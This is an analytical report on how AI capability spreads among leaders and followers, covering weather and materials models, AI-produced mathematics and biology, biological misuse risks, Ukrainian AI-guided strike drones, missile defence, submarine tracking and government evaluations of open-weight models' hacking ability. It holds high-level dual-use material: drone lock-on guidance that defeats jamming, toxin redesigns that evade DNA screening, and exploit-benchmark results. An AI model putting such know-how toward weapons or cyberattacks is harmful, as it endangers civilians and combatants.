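Developers trained nearly all the leading AI weather models on ERA5, a free hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which more than thirty states support. Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, used it for its Pangu-Weather model in 2023, training four networks for about 16 days each on 192 Nvidia processors of a type introduced in 2017. DeepMind's GraphCast, published the same year, needed 32 of Google's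 own processors for about four weeks. At $3 an hour for each processor, that training would cost around $65,000. GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures and made a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

Public weather agencies soon ran their own AI models. ECMWF put its model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025, about 15 months after the GraphCast paper. It reported improvements of up to 20% over its physics model on some measures and said a forecast used about a thousandth of the energy that the physics model needed. In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, began running a model it had built from GraphCast and trained further on its own data. A 16-day forecast took 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's conventional model needed. The new model was better than the conventional one at predicting the paths of tropical storms but worse at predicting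 their strength.

AI weather models often forecast extremes poorly, partly because training for a low average error favours smooth, cautious forecasts. In 2025 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models. These may be the forecasts that matter most to a government that wants warning of disasters.

The savings also exclude the work of estimating current weather conditions. ECMWF and NOAA do this by combining readings from satellites, balloons, ships and aircraft with a physics model, and most AI models start their forecasts from the result. A small country can therefore run an excellent forecast on one processor as long as others keep sharing their data. If it lost access, it would have little to feed into its model.

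In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) apply this to weapons design, treating weather as representative of the complicated simulations that weapons designers use. They work at or with Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory. One weather model, FourCastNet, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than conventional methods, a speedup that Generous and colleagues calculate faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. But weather models can be trained on decades of hourly records. Nobody has an equivalent for nuclear explosions, and whatever records exist are secret, so only a few established nuclear powers could make much use of this approach.

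### DeepMind's predicted materials

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that GNoME, a model for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Generous and colleagues note that finding that many stable structures would have taken more than a century at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year. They accept the claim without questioning it, but chemists who looked through the list were less impressed.

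DeepMind checked its proposed crystals mainly with another calculation, using standard quantum-mechanical software to estimate each crystal's energy. It counted a crystal as stable if breaking up into other known compounds would not lower that energy. This test is useful, but it ignores temperature and does not show how to make the material or whether it would be good for anything.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. More than 18,000 of the proposed materials, or about 5%, contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements so scarce that hardly anyone could use them. Others looked like small variations on known compounds. DeepMind stood by its paper, which reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. Those 736 structures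 are good evidence that the model can identify crystals that can exist, but they don't show how many of the rest are worth making.

Researchers in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made none. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known compound in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The prediction software had listed a perfectly ordered version of that compound as a new material. The software that analysed the samples then matched them to that prediction, so it repeated the error.

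### Discoveries by general-purpose models in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased general-purpose model had written most of the manuscripts. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some manuscripts solve a problem completely, and others make only partial progress.

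OpenAI supplied machine-checked proofs in the Lean language for roughly 42% of the main results, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The rest depend on people or other models to find any mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one invalidated an argument in that paper and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

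Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how far to trust the successes. Suppose a model correctly solves 320 of 4,000 problems (8%) and writes convincing but false proofs for about 74 of the remaining 3,680 (2%). Nearly a fifth of its apparent successes would then be wrong.

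Closer checks have found many mistakes but few fatal ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for reviewing papers, checked eleven OpenAI preprints and found in each a significant mistake that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex reviewed a repaired proof three times and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it.

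Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but somebody still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Researchers led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a larger mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but with a different proof from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

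People make the same kind of error. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them.

Anthropic's enzyme discovery is harder to assess because it had no comparable automatic check. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that about 950 agents running on Claude had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a series of short repeated DNA sequences beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR,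 the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. People carried out all the laboratory experiments.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had identified the repeated sequences more than a year earlier. They had not published their work, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

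NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. If it didn't, the agents independently found in a day something that specialists had kept unpublished, which is impressive even though they were not first. If it did, the episode is much weaker evidence of what Claude can discover. Nobody yet knows what the system they found does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

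### Replacing specialist models or running them

In mathematics, general-purpose models have largely replaced specialised ones at finding new proofs. In 2024, two DeepMind systems, one trained to write formal proofs and the other built for geometry, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached gold while writing in ordinary English. OpenAI says a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, also produced its May 2026 disproof of a well-known conjecture about distances between points.

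Specialised systems remain strong at writing proofs in Lean. Others were invited to submit formal proofs of the 50 theorems, and by 2 October 2026 the company Axiom Math's prover had completed 40. A harness running the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 had completed 33, only one fewer than a harness running GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong commercial model. All 50 theorems already had published proofs, so the contest tested translation into Lean more than discovery.

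Biologists seem more likely to connect general-purpose models to specialised tools. Luebbert and her colleagues asked several AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not reliable enough to build a research dataset. When the researchers gave the agents a small conventional program made for the task, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A better general-purpose model might eventually have reached that accuracy without the program, but the program was cheap and gave the same answer every time.

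Some researchers are trying to teach language models to predict molecular structures directly, as *Calpha* (2026) does. Claims of success need careful checking. *Calpha* could not fully reproduce the reported accuracy of another published model, and found that 271 of the 449 proteins in that model's folding test also appeared in its public training data. For now, a general-purpose model that runs AlphaFold or Boltz-2 is more likely to get a good structure than one that predicts the structure itself.

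On some problems, an even narrower tool can match or beat a specialist model like AlphaFold 3. TCRmodel2, which handles only T-cell receptors, did about as well on them as AlphaFold 3. A drug-docking model trained further on one family of proteins beat both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 at one unusual type of binding. A university could make tools like these, but they would be useful only to the few people working on the same problem.

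### From a prediction to a product

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so faster design could have saved at most two days. Testing and manufacturing took up almost all of the eleven months before American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, despite generous funding and strong incentives to hurry.

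Ordinary drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop. If finding a candidate takes 4 years out of 12, making that stage ten times faster shortens the whole process to 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. Faster paperwork saves less. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*, reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut one documentation job from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. A saving of ten weeks is less than 2% of a ten-year development process.

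Better predictions could help more by reducing failures. Only about one drug in ten that enters human trials wins approval, so doubling that rate would halve the number of trials needed for each success. There are signs of better prediction at the laboratory stage. Collison reports in *Arc Discoveries* that Germinal, an AI system that designs antibodies, produces working designs up to 22% of the time. At that rate, ten independent designs give a 92% chance of at least one success, where scientists might otherwise have screened thousands. But an antibody that works in the laboratory may still prove unsafe or ineffective in people.

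New materials face similar delays. A factory has to make them in quantity, at consistent quality, from ingredients it can buy. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and missiles. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports and gained leverage over the United States. The refining chemistry was decades old, so China's advantage came from its refineries. A country that led in predicting new materials could still depend on a rival to produce them.

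Private data can also keep an advantage from spreading. Five drug companies have teamed up to train OpenFold3 further on structures from their own laboratories, using software that keeps each company's data private. A follower with unusual data, such as decades of patient records from a national health service, can bargain with it even if its AI is mediocre.

Few of these obstacles apply to mathematics. Generous and colleagues estimate that a thousand AI-generated ideas for breaking a code might cost a few hundred dollars, while one longshot idea from human experts might cost a million. At 30 cents each, the AI's ideas could be three million times less likely to work and still be better value, provided that a computer can check each one cheaply and they don't all fail for the same reason. A government that found a way to break widely used encryption could start reading messages almost at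 once and would have good reason to keep the method secret. No mathematics published so far is known to provide such a method. But OpenAI is holding back a 1,147-page proof about quantum physics while a committee of physicists checks it, which shows that a company can have an important result for some time before others see it.

### Misuse of biological models

A model that designs useful proteins might also help somebody design harmful ones. The nearest demonstration involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for variants of a phage called ΦX174, and that 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains that ΦX174 is an easy subject because it has only about 5,000 letters of DNA and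 scientists have studied it more than any other phage. The result shows that AI can write a small working virus when it has a similar natural virus to work from, but not that anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people.

Developers have tried to limit the risk by withholding training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for its genome model, Evo 2. This makes misuse harder, but Evo 2 is open-weight, so someone with enough skill could train it further on the missing data.

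Many companies that make DNA to order provide another check by comparing orders with lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. The team did not make any of the toxins. It worked with the software's suppliers on an update that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences.

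Generous and colleagues judged in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a whole society, but warned that this might not last. Like a drug company, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But they don't need to run safety trials, win approval or manufacture a consistent product, so the delays that slow medicine give less protection against deliberate harm.

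## Narrow systems in military defence

Much of the fighting in Ukraine now depends on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera and that usually carry explosives. Both sides try to jam them by broadcasting radio noise, so that the pilot loses the picture or the controls. A small vision model on the drone can finish the attack without the pilot. Hundreds of companies could build such a system, but only a few states could track submarines across an ocean or defend a country against ballistic missiles.

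### How a drone stays on its target

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company. A pilot flew a drone towards a moving car and selected the car on his screen. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer can take over for about the last 500 metres of a flight.

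After lock-on, the software many times a second takes a new picture from the camera, finds the target in it, works out how far the drone is off course, and steers to correct the error. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, says The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone. A neural network updates the target's outline as the view changes. The software runs entirely on the drone, so it needs no radio link, and it doesn't need a large language model.

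Portable jammers protect a circle of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 10 seconds to cross 250 metres. In that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 110 metres, so a drone that kept going straight would probably miss. A drone that locks on from 500 metres is already following the truck when the drone enters the jammed area. This guidance can help even without jamming, because the pilot's signals may arrive two or three seconds late.

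Software needs little data to follow an object that the pilot has marked, because it can use the object's appearance at lock-on. It needs many labelled pictures, taken from different heights and in different seasons, to recognise a tank unaided. Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large dataset of such pictures with help from volunteers, and approved companies can train models on selected footage inside a protected system. The ministry tests models on separate pictures, including some of tanks hidden in bushes or under nets. CSIS reports that several small models, each for one kind of footage, have been more accurate than a single large one. The small models also run on cheap chips, and developers can often start from open-source vision software.

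*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. A rich country at peace can't film such footage itself. Ukraine therefore has data to offer allies that have much better general-purpose models, and *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* (Forces News, 2026) reports that Ukraine is willing to share data with Britain.

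The Fourth Law's module, which consists of a camera and a small computer board, cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS studied it, and dozens of manufacturers were already fitting it to their drones. Forces News reports that Ukraine had seven drone companies when Russia invaded in 2022 and now has 500.

### How much guidance helps

CSIS reported that guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the modules, not from a trial comparing guided and unguided drones against similar targets. The lower range has some independent support, as the British defence think tank RUSI estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. But operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50%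 of the time without guidance, so guidance may only roughly double these pilots' success rate.

The guidance module is worth buying even if its makers exaggerate its accuracy. If it adds $100 to the cost of a $500 drone and raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. It would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 18%. The module also reduces the need for skilled pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

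A hit may still fail to destroy the target. CSIS notes that guidance gets a drone to a tank, but not reliably to the tank's weakest point. If half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise to 2.5 times the original number, so Breaking Defense (2025) was too optimistic in suggesting that fitting guidance to half of Ukraine's drones could easily mean a twelve-fold increase in killing power.

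Countermeasures have also improved. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Part of the benefit of guidance may therefore have been to slow that decline.

### Deployment and countermeasures

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. It is unclear whether Ukraine met that aim, but use has grown. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on first-person-view (FPV) drones to 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, and that spring they began to attack Russian supply convoys far behind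 the front.

The Hornet is one of these longer-range drones. According to a single defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance. That is about 110 a day. The Hornet comes from an American company, Perennial Autonomy, so it is weaker evidence of Ukraine's ability to supply itself than the FPV modules are.

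The same kind of guidance can also help shoot down drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June 2026 that a new interceptor system automated 95% of the work of destroying a Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia uses. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026), he said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. A person still chose the target and gave the order. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to stay for some time, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

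Russia was not far behind Ukraine in using drones with AI. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes a Russian drone, Tyuvik, which its developers say can strike a target on its own after an operator picks it. Ukrainian officials noticed Russia using more drones with AI in May 2025, and Ukraine's own large-scale use began that year. This suggests a lag of months at most, though it doesn't show that the Russian drones worked as well as Ukraine's. CNAS found the same pattern earlier in the war, when Ukraine innovated first with commercial technology and Russia quickly adapted and copied its successes.

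CSIS argues that encryption protects Ukraine's lead, since an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks but cannot easily read the software. Encryption may protect a particular product, but it doesn't stop Russia from writing its own version with the same open-source tools and its own footage.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. These drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). A cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets the pilot see and steer until impact.

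Guidance that resists jamming still fails if the camera can't see the target or something stops the drone. Smoke, fog and camouflage can hide a vehicle, decoys can attract the drone, and netting can catch it. An army can also attack the people who launch the drones, as Russia's Rubicon units do, according to Forces News. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI finding, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, that about 10% of long-range drones get through air defences at well-defended sites. A better vision model would not help any of the other 90% that Russia destroys before they see the target.

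### Combining sensors across a whole front

Commanders want one map that combines reports from drones, satellites, radars, microphones and intercepted messages. Making that map is harder than guiding one drone, because the software has to work out which reports describe the same object, how old each report is and how reliable it is. Ukraine's Delta system takes in tens of terabytes of data a day and shows enemy positions on a map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet.

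Delta shows that a country much poorer than the United States can do some of this. Some of the sensors are cheap. The Ukrainian network Zvook listens for aircraft with microphone stations that cost around $500 each and can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away. At that range a station covers about 72 square kilometres, so covering all of Ukraine would take at least 8,300 stations. These would cost a little over $4 million, not counting staff, communications and the extra stations needed for overlapping coverage. The system can learn to recognise a new type of drone after about a week of collecting recordings.

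The expensive parts of a fusion system are satellites, large radars and secure long-distance communications, and Ukraine relies on foreign suppliers for much of this. Good fusion software is much less useful to a state if a supplier can cut off much of its input. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. Russia has a similar weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ukraine succeeded in restricting Russia's use of Starlink, an American company's satellite network, on long-range drones.

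### Missile defence

Intercontinental missiles carry their warheads through space for most of the flight. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can hide the warhead among cheap decoys. A narrow AI system might tell them apart by small differences in how they move, cool or reflect radar. But the defender has few recordings of an enemy's real decoys to train on, and the enemy can change the design.

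Suppose a defender fires four interceptors at each of 100 warheads, and each interceptor has an independent 50% chance of success. About six warheads get through. If AI raised the chance to 80%, all four interceptors would miss a given warhead only 0.16% of the time, and the defender would have about an 85% chance of stopping all 100. The attacker could respond by adding three convincing decoys for each warhead. The same 400 interceptors would then have to cover 400 objects, and about 20 warheads would get through.

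If the AI could recognise every decoy, decoys would no longer help the attacker. The attacker could still build more warheads, and the defender would need four more interceptors for each one. Only a state that can afford thousands of interceptors, and the radars and satellites to direct them, could benefit much from the better software.

### Whether nuclear forces can stay hidden

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike and reach the attacker. Submarine tracking could help an attacker destroy more of those weapons before launch, and missile defence could stop more of the rest, so the two are more dangerous together than either is alone. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a state's 200 warheads, and the attacker's defences had a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining 10, the attacker would have a 35% chance of escaping retaliation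 altogether and a 65% chance of losing at least one city. Even systems this capable might therefore not tempt a sensible leader to attack.

Pruet and colleagues point out that three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines being hard to find. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull from background noise and combine it with other signals. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to deploy. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

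A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that is ten times as sensitive can detect it only about 2.2 times as far away. If today's sensors had a range of 1 kilometre, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 300,000 of them. A thousandfold improvement in sensitivity would extend the range to 10 kilometres and cut the number to about 3,200, which a rich navy could perhaps afford. Waves and changes in the Earth's magnetic field also create noise, so much of the improvement would have to come from software.

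Small nuclear powers would be at risk first. Britain has four missile submarines and often has only one on patrol. An enemy with an independent 90% chance of tracking each submarine would have a 90% chance of finding that one, but only a 43% chance of finding all eight if a larger fleet had eight at sea. Missiles carried on trucks are at risk from AI that searches satellite pictures. However, in the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. The attacker would therefore need almost continuous pictures, or missiles that it could redirect in flight.

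Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even general AI would make a disarming strike attractive. He argues that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than stopping them, and that a single successful retaliatory attack could do intolerable harm. Better tracking and missile defence would weaken the first two claims, so those two alone are not enough to conclude that nuclear forces will stay safe.

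His broader point, that every innovation in war provokes a counter-innovation, is more persuasive. Navies could make submarines quieter, send out decoys or keep the boats in better-protected waters, and AI could help with all three. The attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its system had found every submarine, even if it could confirm individual sightings. A team searching software for flaws has the same problem, but it can release a patch and keep looking, while an attacker that overlooks one submarine may not get another chance.

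Deterrence can become less stable even if the submarines remain hidden. A state that thinks its weapons are about to become vulnerable may authorise officers to fire without orders, or prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. Gradual progress in tracking would therefore be less dangerous than a sudden breakthrough or a false rumour of one.

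### Fielding speed and economic strength

The drone war suggests that a good system already in use may be worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the American military needs tested systems that fit the task more than it needs the latest frontier model. Certifying a supplier and its model may take over a year. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

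Suppose the leader develops a system first but takes 14 months to put it into service. A follower develops an equivalent six months later and fields it in two months. The follower's soldiers then have it six months before the leader's do. Some Ukrainian companies work at roughly the follower's speed. *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system* (2026) reports that F-Drones began developing its interceptor in autumn 2024, tested it successfully the next summer, and was delivering it by autumn 2025.

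This advantage may not last. Much of the delay in fielding comes from testing software and connecting it to other equipment, and a strong general-purpose model could do much of that work. The leader might then also field systems fastest, unless its delays come mainly from law and bureaucracy.

A long war also uses up equipment, which favours larger economies. Weisiger expects firepower to destroy even advanced platforms quickly in a war between capable militaries, so how fast a country could replace them would limit what AI could achieve. Germany fielded the first operational jet fighters and long-range ballistic missiles in the Second World War, but lost to countries that could produce far more. Pruet and colleagues also put economic strength ahead of particular weapons, and think private spending on advanced AI may already exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

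The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power mainly by spreading through a whole economy over decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States gained more because it spread machine-based manufacturing across more industries and trained many ordinary engineers to use it. Ding agrees with The Cipher Brief that being first to invent something matters less than using it widely. But on his account, a state with a weak economy would still fall behind even if it fielded clever drones quickly.

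The two arguments are partly about different timescales. A small country that fears invasion next year needs weapons that work by then, and if they deter the attack, it may never fight a long war. A country planning for 2045 should probably care more about its engineers, factories and power supply. Larger states also have other ways to fight. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk of RUSI advises Western militaries not to depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, given the problems Ukraine's forces have had with them.

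Fielding drones quickly still depends on industry, because a country can download a vision model in minutes but may need years to build factories for motors, batteries and chips. Ukraine produced 96.2% of the drones its forces used in 2024, but many of the parts came from abroad, and CSIS notes that China had banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine. F-Drones now makes its own engines and flight controllers to reduce its dependence on Chinese parts.

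## How quickly followers catch up

Russia seems to have started using AI-guided drones within months of Ukraine, and open protein models good enough for ordinary work appeared about six months after AlphaFold 3. Researchers can measure the lag more carefully in hacking, because they can give old and new models the same tasks and see which perform equally well. The leaders in hacking are American companies that sell access to closed models, whose parameters they keep private. The followers with the best results are Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

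### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

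AISI used 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, attacking weak encryption and working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 typically needed more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives the lag as 4.3 months. AISI matches V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier. Clark places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, so its lag may be a little longer than 5 months.

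AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been a leading model for security.

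Small weaknesses add up in a long attack. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes 32 steps in a row about 52% of the time, but at 95% per step it does so only 19% of the time. This calculation ignores the model's chances to notice a mistake and try again. Compounding failures could explain the longer lag, but AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't do the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats results on the networks as weaker evidence.

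The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. A follower could therefore make about 70 full-length runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts are useful when failures do no harm, as in AISI's simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

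AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Those jumps show why a lag in months can mislead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives it only 21.4% on ExploitBench, which awards partial credit for each stage of an exploit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind by date, but its score was little more than a third of the leader's.

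Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points lower than GPT-5.5. It scored 36 points lower on PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private, in which models translate programs from one programming language to another. The gap may be wider because PortBench is harder, but developers can also train on public problems, on purpose or by accident, which can raise their scores on public tests.

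### Kimi K3 and later models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same results.

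K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so by this standard the lag was about three months. But two closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten, so an attacker would much prefer either of them. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

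The next open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, improved most where K3 had been weakest. Z.ai announced it in August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety checks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, according to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a leading model, at finding flaws but still well behind at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

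Anthropic's researchers instead compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic has reason to stress the danger of open weights, because it competes with Z.ai and restricts its own strongest models. But Z.ai's 54.4% is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, so the comparison looks about right.

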